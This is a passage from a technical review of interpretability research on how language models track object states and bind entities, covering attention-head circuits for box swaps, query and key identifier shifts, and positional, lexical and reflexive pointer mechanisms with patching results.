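| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | Box 3 still has the hat | 84% | 49% |
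| Boxes 0 and 3 both have a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 still has a pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | Box 0 has the peach | 62% | 1% |

The second situation is the fairest test. The first gives an instruction that is impossible to follow, so a person might assume that the writer had the wrong box in mind and take the hat out of Box 3. Because the instruction in the second is clear, only a failure to keep the boxes apart explains the mistake. Erasing the tag at the best single layer restored the missing pill in 73% of CodeLlama-13B's errors and 74% of Llama-3.1-70B's, so the tag seems to be responsible for most of them.

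The third situation also depends on the order of the operations. Erasing the tag corrected only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's errors there, and Tang and colleagues think the model also fails to apply the two operations in the right order. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this mistake, so a later PUT can override the tag in at least some models. (Erasing the tag corrected half of its errors, but at a rate of 1% there were only about three to correct.)

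Tang and colleagues did not find a circuit for REMOVE. They tested whether the REMOVE sentence sends later heads the position of the object to leave out, as the Position Transmitters send the position of the object to fetch. If so, copying in the whole sentence's activations from a prompt that removed an object in a different position should make the model leave out a different object. This worked in at most about 15% of 200 cases. Some positional information may be present, but it is not the main signal. Which heads read the tag is unknown.

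### A circuit for swaps

A swap sentence names two boxes but no objects, so the model cannot handle it by tagging a word. Oh and Demberg traced how information about the boxes and the object reaches the colon after "Answer" in Gemma-2-9B. Information about the object, "sock", moves directly from its place in the list to the colon in later layers. Information about Boxes R and S matters mainly from the swap sentence onwards and passes through several tokens before it reaches the colon.

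Oh and Demberg take the direct route of "sock" as evidence against a global update, because they would expect such an update to make the object pass through the updated box. This doesn't quite follow, since the model could rewrite the boxes' identifiers at the swap and leave the word where it is. A later lookback would still fetch "sock" from the list.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on the choice. They copied the activation at the full stop after the swap from a counterfactual run and asked about all three boxes. If that token held a complete updated record, the patch should have changed the answers about every box the counterfactual affected, but it had a clear effect only for the box in the original question. Patching the colon had a stronger and more consistent effect for all three. The colon result is less informative because the information the model uses to answer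 has to reach the colon under either hypothesis. Patching only the full stop would also miss a record spread over the rest of the swap sentence.

Path patching then produced a circuit with five groups of heads.

| Group | Role | Heads left in Gemma-2-9B | Link to the next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding anchors (E) | Write the identity of the other box in the swap | 0 | Value |
| Swap position transmitters (D) | Carry this information along the swap | 1 | Query |
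| Position updaters (C) | Attend to the box whose identifier the question now needs | 9 | Value |
| Dereferencers (B) | Read that identifier for use at the colon | 17 | Query |
| Answer retrievers (A) | Attend to the object and copy it | 11 | Output |

The last query link, from the dereferencers to the answer retrievers, corresponds to the one between the Position Transmitters and the Value Fetchers in the static circuit. The other query link has no counterpart in that circuit, where the Structure Readers affect the Position Detectors through their values. Here the swap position transmitters change where the position updaters attend, which would be the step where the model applies the rule and turns 0 into 1.

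Oh and Demberg tested each circuit on 300 new prompts by mean-ablating all the heads outside it. They counted an answer as correct if the right object scored above the other objects in the prompt, so guessing among three objects would give an accuracy of 0.33.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
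| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The case for these heads is quite good, but the case for the five roles is weaker. Oh and Demberg borrowed the roles from the Llama-7B study to interpret their results, although they selected the heads independently. Their search also ran for five rounds and kept a fixed number of heads in each, so it would have returned five groups whatever the mechanism was.

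Pruning then removed all the binding anchors in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B. Oh and Demberg suggest that the residual stream may already hold the information by that point. The swap position transmitters in Gemma-2-9B were reduced to a single head in layer 17. Three of the nine position updaters are in earlier layers, so they cannot receive anything from it. The evidence for the query link that would carry out the remapping is therefore rather weak in the model they studied most closely.

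The evidence for the dereferencers is stronger. Oh and Demberg replaced only these heads' attention weights at the colon with weights from a prompt where the answer was the first object instead of the second. The logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, rose by 6.79. In a control prompt with a new object in the same position, the new object's logit rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore affect which position the model retrieves from, and edits to their queries in Gemma-2-9B support the same conclusion. The result was similar in the other models except Llama-3.2-3B.

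### What the operation sentence stores

A model that answers by redirecting a pointer might still store the new state in the tokens of the swap sentence without using it. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, tested this by blocking attention to the initial list, so that the model could attend only to the question and a sentence such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". The sentence names no objects, but its keys and values come from activations that the model computed after processing the list. Three models named the right object at most 6% of the time. Wu and Shomali then trained a small add-on that changed how the question and answer tokens read those keys and values, without changing the keys and values themselves. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 100%.

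The original models therefore already contained the information, in a form they hardly used for answering. A linear probe on one layer may miss information that a trained reader can recover, which also limits what we can conclude from the probes on the operation sentences. However, the add-on might compute something new from what it reads, and Wu and Shomali had no control to rule this out.

They compared the two hypotheses more directly with short programs that swap two variables. They replaced the keys and values of the swap line with those from the swap line of a program with different numbers, leaving the original assignments visible. If Llama-3.1-8B read its answer from an updated record in the swap line, it should have returned the other program's result. It did so in 1.3% of answers, and in 82% it applied the swap to the original program's numbers.

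The line does affect where the model looks. In a program containing `a = b + 1`, Wu and Shomali replaced that line's keys and values with those from a program with the same numbers but the line `a = c + 1`. The untrained model then answered with the value of `c` plus one 64% of the time, compared with 1% without the replacement. The information is mainly at the name of the variable that the line reads, in layers 12 to 15. In the trained readers, that token supplied the value of `b` before the addition, and the readers added one only when the question asked about `a`. So even the record that training made accessible mostly contains what the operation read, and the readers still have to compute the result when the question is asked.

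### Models trained to compose updates

Transformers can learn to combine updates as they go. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 permutations (rearrangements of three or five objects) and had them predict the arrangement after each one. Permutations are associative, so $a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$ and a model can combine neighbouring pairs first. In the mechanism that best fits many of the trained models, the activation at token $t$ after layer $l$ represents the product of the last $2^l$ permutations:

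$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1} \cdots a_t$$

Each layer doubles the stretch of text the activation covers, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. Other models first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then worked out the rest in a similar way. Probes and patching gave matching results for both mechanisms. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model applied the permutations one by one or combined them all in a fixed number of layers.

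In these models, activations partway through the network represent the combined effect of several updates. Tang and colleagues looked for such representations in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B but did not find them. They suspect that the prompts explain the difference. In the box task, the objects appear in the text and the operations refer to them by name, so a model can collect the relevant words at the end and has less need to represent each change. They did not test this explanation, and it does not easily account for swaps. A swap sentence doesn't name the objects, yet the evidence from swaps also suggests that models work out the contents when the question is asked. However, the circuit experiments used only one swap, so there were no successive updates to combine.

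The training may matter as much as the prompts. Li and colleagues gave their models the correct arrangement after every permutation, whereas ordinary text rarely states what has changed after each event. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-0.6B on Python sessions of 64 commands that shuffled variables, with occasional print statements to reveal part of the state. When the commands were simple swaps, accuracy dropped quickly as the print statements became less frequent. With arbitrary permutations, the model did not learn the task. A pretrained model may therefore have seen too few intermediate states in training to learn to compose updates, even if it could represent them. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the mechanisms they found on situations described in ordinary language.

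Long sequences of swaps are still hard for much stronger models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well when each update directly gave a variable a new value, but did no better than chance on problems with swaps once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

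## Whether the identifier is matched through queries or keys

In the swap circuit, heads called dereferencers attend from the final colon to the pair in the list that the question now requires. If these heads work by lookback, an identifier in their queries must match the same identifier in their keys. Oh and Demberg tested this by changing the identifier in the queries alone, in the keys alone, and then in both.

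### What a match requires

The earlier toy head had the key (1,0) at "apple" and (0,1) at "clock", and its query (0,4) selected "clock". Changing the query to (4,0) moves attention to "apple", and so does swapping the two keys. Doing both returns attention to "clock", because the new query matches the new key there. A head that finds an item by matching an identifier in its query against the keys should show all three results.

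A decomposition that Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* explains why one result is not enough. They split each query and key into its average over many prompts, marked with a bar, and its deviation from that average, marked with a tilde:

$$q^\top k = \tilde{q}^\top \tilde{k} + \bar{q}^\top \tilde{k} + \tilde{q}^\top \bar{k} + \bar{q}^\top \bar{k}$$

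The two terms with $\bar{k}$ add the same amount to every item's score, so they don't favour any item. The term $\bar{q}^\top \tilde{k}$ favours the same items whatever the query is, for example recent items in some heads. Only $\tilde{q}^\top \tilde{k}$ depends on how both the query and the key vary, so any match between them must come from this term.

A key shift can move attention without any pointer, by raising one item's attention score for every query. A query shift is harder to explain without a pointer, because it changes the relative attention to two items only if it aligns with a difference between their keys. Applying both shifts together tests whether the two edits act on the same identifier.

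### Exchanging the attention weights

Oh and Demberg had already shown, by exchanging attention weights, that the dereferencers' attention affects the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, weights from a counterfactual prompt that lists Box S before Box R raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original list, by 6.79, compared with 0.26 for "egg", the new object in the control.

The control result was almost certain in advance, since attention weights contain no words and "egg" does not occur in the original prompt. The 6.79 is more informative, but it doesn't show how these heads select a position, because the exchange replaces the attention weights after they have been computed from the queries and keys. A head that matched on the name "S" would also have attended to the first pair in the counterfactual prompt.

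The same exchange in the answer retrievers, which copy the object to the output, raised "rabbit" by 2.17 and lowered "egg" by 0.29. Oh and Demberg report that exchanging the answer retrievers' weights in the other models raised "egg" instead, which is puzzling if the exchange replaced only weights.

### Shifting the identifiers

To change an identifier without changing the words, Oh and Demberg used mean differences, as Feng and Steinhardt had done in the residual stream. They ran 100 prompts with random words. For each dereferencer, they averaged the queries at the colon over the prompts whose answer had identifier $k$, which gives $\mu^Q(k)$. They averaged the keys at the box and object tokens of pair $k$ to get $\mu^K(k)$. The directions from identifier $i$ to identifier $j$ are

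$$\Delta^Q(i \to j) = \mu^Q(j) - \mu^Q(i), \qquad \Delta^K(i \to j) = \mu^K(j) - \mu^K(i)$$

Suppose the right answer has identifier $i$. The query shift makes the head look for $j$:

$$q \leftarrow q + \Delta^Q(i \to j)$$

The key shift leaves the query alone and exchanges the identifiers of the two pairs:

$$k_s \leftarrow k_s + \Delta^K(i \to j) \ \text{ for tokens } s \text{ of pair } i, \qquad k_s \leftarrow k_s + \Delta^K(j \to i) \ \text{ for tokens } s \text{ of pair } j$$

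The combined condition applies both changes. Oh and Demberg's explanation mentions only the keys of pair $i$, which leaves some doubt about whether pair $j$'s keys also changed. If they did not, both pairs would have identifier $j$, and a head that matched identifiers perfectly would split its attention between them instead of returning to pair $i$.

They measured the effects on 300 prompts in three ways. With $M_k$ as the total attention to the box and object tokens of pair $k$, and $z(O_k)$ as the logit of its object, the first two are

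$$\Delta R = \left[\log \frac{M_j}{M_i}\right]_{\text{patched}} - \left[\log \frac{M_j}{M_i}\right]_{\text{original}}$$

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \big[z(O_j) - z(O_i)\big]_{\text{patched}} - \big[z(O_j) - z(O_i)\big]_{\text{original}}$$

The published formula for $\Delta R$ also adds a small constant to each $M$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The remaining measure, the switch fraction, is the share of prompts in which the pair with the most attention changes from $i$ to $j$. The table gives $\Delta R$, with a random vector of the same length as a control.

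| Model | Random vector | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma-2-9B shows all three results. The query shift multiplied the ratio of attention between the two pairs by about 14 and the key shift multiplied it by about 8, while the combined shift left it almost unchanged. The switch fractions follow the same pattern, at 0.47 for the query shift, 0.31 for the key shift and 0.12 for both, compared with 0.06 for the random vector. Even the query shift left the most attended pair unchanged in just over half of the prompts, so the estimated direction captures only part of what determines attention.

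The effects on the output do not cancel as well.

| Model | Random vector | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | 4.25 | 3.51 | 1.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.69 | 0.41 | 0.10 | −0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.02 | 0.83 | 2.92 | 1.05 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the combined shift still moved the logits by 1.57 towards the wrong object, about three times as much as the random vector did, possibly because $M_k$ adds up attention to the box and to the object, which have very different effects on the answer. Shifting only the keys at the boxes gave a $\Delta R$ of 1.92 but changed the logits by 0.04, while shifting only the keys at the objects gave a $\Delta R$ of 2.25 and changed the logits by 4.35. The combined shift could therefore restore each pair's total attention while moving some of it between the box and the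 object, which would change what the heads copy.

The effects in Gemma-3-12B have the expected signs but are too small to be strong evidence. A random vector changed the logits more than any of the three identifier shifts in the table, and it also switched the most attended pair more often than the query shift did (8% of prompts against 4%). Oh and Demberg report averages without standard errors, so it is hard to tell these effects from noise. The selection of heads may partly explain the small effects, because the 29 dereferencers in this model include heads in layers 0, 1 and 3, where the colon can hardly have received a pointer yet.

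### Why the Llama results are ambiguous

In both Llama models, the key shift moved attention, the query shift moved it no more than the control did, and the two shifts did not cancel when combined. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama relies more on binding information in the keys. Llama-3.2-3B answers only 71% of the questions correctly, so they also checked whether its mistakes explained the results. On the prompts it got right, the results were almost the same: −0.48 for the query shift, 1.36 for the key shift and 1.73 for both.

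The keys can't be the whole explanation, though. The model computes the list's keys before it processes the swap or the question, so they are the same whichever box the question names. If a head attends to different pairs depending on the question, the difference has to come from its query. Either Llama's queries contain a pointer that the mean difference misses, or these heads do not select the pair. It is quite plausible that they do not select it in Llama-3.2-3B, where exchanging attention weights did not show a clear pointer role for the dereferencers.

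Llama-3.1-8B shows some signs of a missed pointer. The key shift changed the logits by 2.92, but adding the query shift reduced this to 1.05, about the same as the random control. If the query shift had no effect on how the heads use the keys, the combined change should have stayed near 2.92. However, the effect could also be smaller if the combined condition changed the keys of only one pair. The attention ratio was 0.98, still well above its control of 0.17.

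Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method would underestimate an identifier that is nonlinear, spread over several subspaces or transformed between layers. There is also a possible bias towards the keys. All four models use rotary embeddings, and Oh and Demberg do not state whether they took the queries and keys before or after the rotation. Suppose they took them afterwards. If $c$ is what all the keys have in common, $d_k$ is the address of pair $k$ and $R_{n_k}$ is the rotation for its token index, then the key direction is

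$$\Delta^K(i \to j) = (R_{n_j} - R_{n_i})\,c + R_{n_j} d_j - R_{n_i} d_i$$

The part with $c$ would be there even if the keys contained no identifiers. Adding it makes a pair appear to be elsewhere in the text, which could redirect a head that is sensitive to location. The query direction has no such part in a fixed template, because the queries all come from the same colon and so have the same rotation. Using vectors taken before the rotation would avoid this problem. Since Oh and Demberg presumably treated all four models alike, this bias could inflate the key effects but wouldn't by itself explain why Gemma-2-9B and the Llama models differ.

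Better evidence of a pointer in Llama-3.1-8B's queries comes from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They gave the instruction-tuned version of the model lists of nine objects in boxes and asked which box held a given object. There were no swaps. For each of nine heads that attended to the correct box reasonably often, they compared queries with keys from the box in the matching place and with keys from the other boxes:

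$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{same place}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{different place}\right]$$

The remainder, $\Delta C$, captures how queries and keys vary together because their places in the list match. Its singular value decomposition gives directions in the query space and the corresponding directions in the key space. Place in the list usually took up only two or three dimensions, where the queries and keys for the same place lined up.

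Lee and colleagues then exchanged the correct box's key with another box's key within this small subspace, using questions about objects left out of the estimate. This moved some of the attention to the other box, whereas exchanging random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. They edited only the keys, so their evidence about the queries is that the place can be decoded from them in a form that matches the keys. Oh and Demberg's weak query effects are therefore more likely due to a poor estimate than to an absent pointer, at least if the heads that handle swaps use similar queries.

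The dereferencers' queries might instead contain the request, with the pointer appearing only in their outputs. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* describes this arrangement in a model that processes images. In the relevant heads, the queries carry the request in the prompt, the keys carry the layout of the image, and the outputs carry the pointer. Patching the queries of eight heads transferred the request 73–81% of the time, while patching queries and image keys together in ten heads transferred the pointer 93–95% of the time. Because the pointer forms while these heads are running, the queries of some heads already include part of it, and the researchers had to rank those heads lower to isolate the request. If Llama's dereferencers worked this way, their queries might specify a box by name, and averaging over random names would remove most of the signal.

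### The earlier analysis in Chinchilla

Before anyone traced the box circuits, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) asked what such queries and keys encode. They studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, as it answered multiple-choice exam questions with options labelled A to D. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. Other heads, called content gatherers, attend to the text of the right option. Path patching showed that content gatherers affect where the correct letter heads attend by changing those heads' queries.

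In this task, the keys alone could in principle identify the answer. Each letter comes before the text of its own option, so the key at "C" can reflect whether A or B was right but not whether C is. Lieberum and colleagues point out that a head could give no attention to letters after the right option and, among the rest, attend more to letters with more wrong options before them. If the answer were C, this rule would select C. They tested this possibility by calculating the four terms of the attention score for 1,024 prompts, with each letter correct in a quarter of them. In every correct letter head, only $\tilde{q}^\top \tilde{k}$ indicated the right letter, so the heads need information from the query as well.

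Lieberum and colleagues then reduced the centred queries and keys to three dimensions, which accounted for about 65–80% of the variance. Attention computed from these reduced vectors worked as well as attention computed from the full ones. The number three is not very surprising, because the averages of four equally common groups, once centred, can span at most three dimensions. The keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each letter pointed towards the matching corner but were much more spread out. They speculate that the spread reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer. If Llama's queries are similarly spread out, a difference between averages would be a rather weak substitute for a query produced when the model is confident.

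Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the three dimensions encode an item's position in the list. The second option is normally always labelled B, so the researchers separated position from letter by relabelling the options with random capitals such as O, E, B and P. The reduced queries and keys then recovered only a third to half of the loss, and pointed in roughly the same directions as before but less strongly. The heads therefore seem to use both general information about position and something specific to the letters A to D. Replacing the letters with the digits 1 to 4 was not informative, because Chinchilla did poorly on those questions.

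The heads probably do not rely on the absolute token index, since prompts of different lengths produced tight clusters. Lieberum and colleagues also cite the success of patching between such prompts, but this is weaker evidence because they transplanted the queries and keys together. A shared token index would still have matched after the move, and the patch did not test the queries or keys alone.

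Later work on smaller models suggests that the mixture of place and letter varies between models. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that activations at the option letters grouped by place in both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Shuffling the letters changed the arrangement of these activations substantially in Qwen3-8B but much less in Llama-3.2-3B, where the arrangement mainly followed the order of the list. They also trained probes to predict the right option. Just after the last option, the probes tracked the right option's place even when the letters were shuffled, while near the answer they tracked the letter to be output. This order fits a head that receives a place and uses it to find a letter, although the probes do not show whether the place reaches that head's query.

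## When position is not enough: retrieval by name and by direct reference

In Chinchilla, the correct letter heads seemed to combine an option's place in the list with something specific to its letter. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2026) reports a similar combination when models retrieve bound entities. The pointer at the last token can hold three kinds of information, and their relative influence depends on the length of the list and the target item's position in it.

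### Three kinds of pointer

In the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", each clause is an entity group. To answer "What does Tim love?", a model could use any of three pointers to find "tea".

| Mechanism | Pointer | How it picks out "tea" |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Fourth" | "Tea" is in the fourth group |
| Lexical | "Tim" | "Tea" is in the same group as "Tim" |
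| Reflexive | "Tea" | The pointer refers to that word directly |

The positional pointer is an ordering ID, the lexical pointer is the queried entity, and the reflexive pointer is a reference to the answer entity itself. For a lookback to work, the token "tea" must hold an address that matches the pointer. That address would be its group's order for the positional pointer, the name "Tim" for the lexical pointer, or an identifier of its own for the reflexive pointer.

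A model might need the reflexive mechanism because tokens cannot attend to later tokens, even though a pointer to "tea" already seems to provide the answer.

### When the answer comes before the queried word

In "Tim loves tea", the name comes first, so a head at "tea" can copy "Tim" there, and the copy can later serve as an address. The answer to "Who loves tea?" is "Tim", so a lexical lookback would need the address "tea" at the token "Tim". No head can put it there, because the model computes the vector at "Tim" only from that token and the ones before it. The order of the group is still available, because it depends only on earlier groups.

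In the reflexive mechanism, a head gets around this by copying a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" in the list. When "tea" appears again in the question, a head there attends back to the first "tea" and copies the pointer. The pointer then moves to the last token, where a later head uses it to attend to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route in Gemma-2-2B by blocking attention from the queried word. For questions whose answer comes first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% when they blocked attention to the word's earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12. For questions whose answer comes after the queried word, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention to every entity in the list in all layers. A lexical pointer requires nothing from the list, because the queried word is already in the question.

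In the Llama-7B circuit, the order reaches the last token through the queried label. If Gemma-2-2B uses the same route, the block should have removed most of the positional signal, and the 90% result would mean that the model can answer nearly all the questions without it.

Exchanging the reflexive information stored at the entities in the list affected the answer in layers 6 to 12, whereas exchanging the positional or lexical information did so in layers 12 to 19. This order also fits the idea that the model has to fetch the pointer before it can fetch the answer.

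### One patch, three foods

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the mechanisms by building pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. The original prompt is the one above, which asks about Tim. The counterfactual prompt recombines the same words: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Its answer is "pie".

They copied the last token's residual stream from the counterfactual run into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The output depends on which part of the copied vector the later layers use.

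| If the later layers use | They look for | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The order | The second group | jam |
| The queried entity | Ann's group | ale |
| The reference to the answer | "Pie" | pie |
| None of these | Tim's group, as before | tea |

All four foods occur in the original text, and the three mechanisms pick out different groups in it. Earlier position tests left out some of these possibilities. The three-box test on Llama-7B used an alternate prompt with different objects and labels, so a lexical or reflexive pointer from that prompt would have had nothing to match in the original list. The test could show that the model uses order but was unlikely to reveal any other mechanism.

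### A pointer to a missing word

The output "pie" has two possible explanations. The vector might contain a reflexive pointer, which later heads match against the list, or it might already contain the word "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues resolved this with counterfactual prompts whose answer does not appear in the original text, such as one in which Ann loves cod. If the vector contains the answer itself, patching it should make the model answer "cod". If it contains a pointer, the original text has no "cod" for the pointer to match, so the model should answer with something else.

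Patching at the layer used in the main experiment did not make Gemma-2-2B answer "cod", but patching one layer later did, so the model can name a food that is missing from the text. The patched vector therefore seems to contain a pointer at the earlier layer and the answer itself at the later one.

A variation with the original prompt pairs led to the same conclusion. The target word was present this time, but the researchers blocked the last token's attention to it. This stopped the model from following the reflexive pointer, but a patch from one layer later still produced the word.

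The reflexive pointer can't simply record a location, because it still leads to "pie" even though the word is in the second group of the counterfactual text and the third group of the original. It must identify the word in a form that keys can match but that the output layer does not yet turn into an answer. A pointer to "pie" therefore differs little from an early representation of "pie", except that the model still has to find the word in the text.

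When a lexical or reflexive pointer had nothing to match, the model relied on position instead, and its answers were spread over groups near the one the patched order indicated.

### Lists of twenty groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 groups in their main experiments. They tested nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on a box task and a task about musicians. They tested two of these, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, on all ten of their tasks. Results were similar across models and tasks. The patched order almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but in the middle of the list it determined only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2B.

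Lexical and reflexive pointers accounted for many of the other cases. In most of the tasks, each group has three entities, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question names two of them and asks for the third. The reflexive mechanism had more influence when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism had more when the answer came last. Both contributed when the answer was in the middle, between the two queried entities.

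The remaining answers matched none of the three predictions, but most came from groups close to the one that the patched order indicated. For example, a pointer to the ninth group might retrieve the item in the eighth or tenth. The order therefore influences more than 20% of answers, though often it only narrows them to the right part of the list.

The 20% comes from a patch that makes the three pointers disagree, whereas in ordinary text they all lead to the same item, so it also doesn't mean that models usually fail in the middle. *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, a set of slides for a conference talk, reports that accuracy stays above 98% as the list grows, even though reliance on position falls. It also reports that when a patch made the order agree with the lexical or reflexive pointer, the model consistently gave the item that both indicated.

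Lists with more groups also contain more tokens. To separate the two effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler to lists of 3 to 19 groups until they were as long as the 20-group prompts. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens. Position gradually lost influence in the middle of the list as the number of groups grew.

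Probes suggest that the problem begins with how the model represents the order. At both the listed entities and the last token, a linear probe could easily identify the first and last groups, but the activations for the middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists. The repeated and skipped answers that Dai and colleagues found in lists of seven boxes may be a mild form of the same problem, although the fixed step size they used could also explain them.

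The purely positional account therefore holds for short lists and for the ends of long ones. In the two-character "beer" experiment, order and name implied different answers. A lexical pointer to Carla would have left the answer at "coffee", but the answer consistently followed order. In the middle of a longer list, position is one of several components of the pointer.

### A formula for the mixture

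Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts how likely the model is to choose each group after a patch. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. The logit for the answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

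The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of exactly one group, by a weight that depends on where that group is in the list. The positional term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of nearby groups. Its width varies with the position in a list of $n$ groups:

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

The width of the curve determines how well position separates neighbouring items. With a width of 0.5, the curve has a height of 0.80 at the right item and 0.11 at the next one. With a width of 3, the heights are 0.133 and 0.126. If $w_{\text{pos}}$ is 10 and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the narrow curve makes the right item about 990 times as likely as its neighbour, and the wide curve only about 1.07 times as likely. A lexical weight of 3 would multiply the odds by about 20, which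 is enough to decide between neighbours when the curve is wide but makes little difference when it is narrow. In Gemma-2-2B, the fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

The researchers ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and split the rest between validation and testing. They scored each prediction by one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed distributions, so 1 means that the two are identical and 0 means that they do not overlap. The table gives the scores for Gemma-2-2B on the music task.

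| Prediction based on | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with position limited to one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Position and reflexive | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Position and lexical | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Lexical and reflexive | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
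| Position alone, limited to one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. What Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the prevailing view, in which the model always picks the group that the order indicates, averages 0.44. This is worse than a uniform guess (about 0.5) because the prevailing view assigns all the probability to one group and scores nothing when that group is close but wrong.

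That comparison somewhat understates how well position alone can do, because a purely positional account need not assume a perfectly sharp pointer. Blurred position alone scores 0.69 to 0.84. In Qwen2.5-7B, it scores 0.78 to 0.86 on the same task, and the full formula scores 0.92 to 0.94. Much of the improvement over the prevailing view therefore comes from allowing position to be imprecise. The rest comes from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Consistent with the account of left-to-right attention, dropping the lexical term hardly changes the score when the answer comes first in its group, and dropping the reflexive term hardly changes it when the answer comes last.

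The researchers averaged over many prompts, so we can't tell from the fitted width what happens in a single run. Each vector might hold a blurred order, or a precise order that is sometimes off by one or two.

The formula also leaves out some interactions between pointers, because each weight depends only on its own pointer's group. When a lexical pointer indicated a group close to the positional one, its effect on the logits grew and the effect of position weakened. A nearby reflexive pointer suppressed the lexical effect. The formula still predicts the averages well.

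### Filler text and the middle of long inputs

Real texts rarely list twenty facts in a row. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote 1,000 filler sentences that mention no entities to track, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups. In Gemma-2-2B on the box task, the balance of mechanisms changed little at first, even when the filler made the text ten times as long.

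With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence, while the share of answers at or near the group indicated by the order rose slightly. The positional information also became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of padding, almost none of it was usable for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but more remained for the second half.

The researchers suggest that this could help explain why models often miss material in the middle of long inputs ("lost in the middle"). If the lexical signal fades as the positional signal gets noisier, neither can compensate for the other. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, but it measures what determines the answer after a patch, not how often the model makes mistakes on ordinary long texts.

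Gemma-2's limited attention range may be another reason for the loss in the first half. In half of the model's layers, attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens, according to the model descriptions in *Shifting Mechanisms* by Enouen and Galhotra (2026). In a text of more than 10,000 tokens, the last token cannot attend directly to the early groups in those layers. Testing models without this limit would show how much it contributes.

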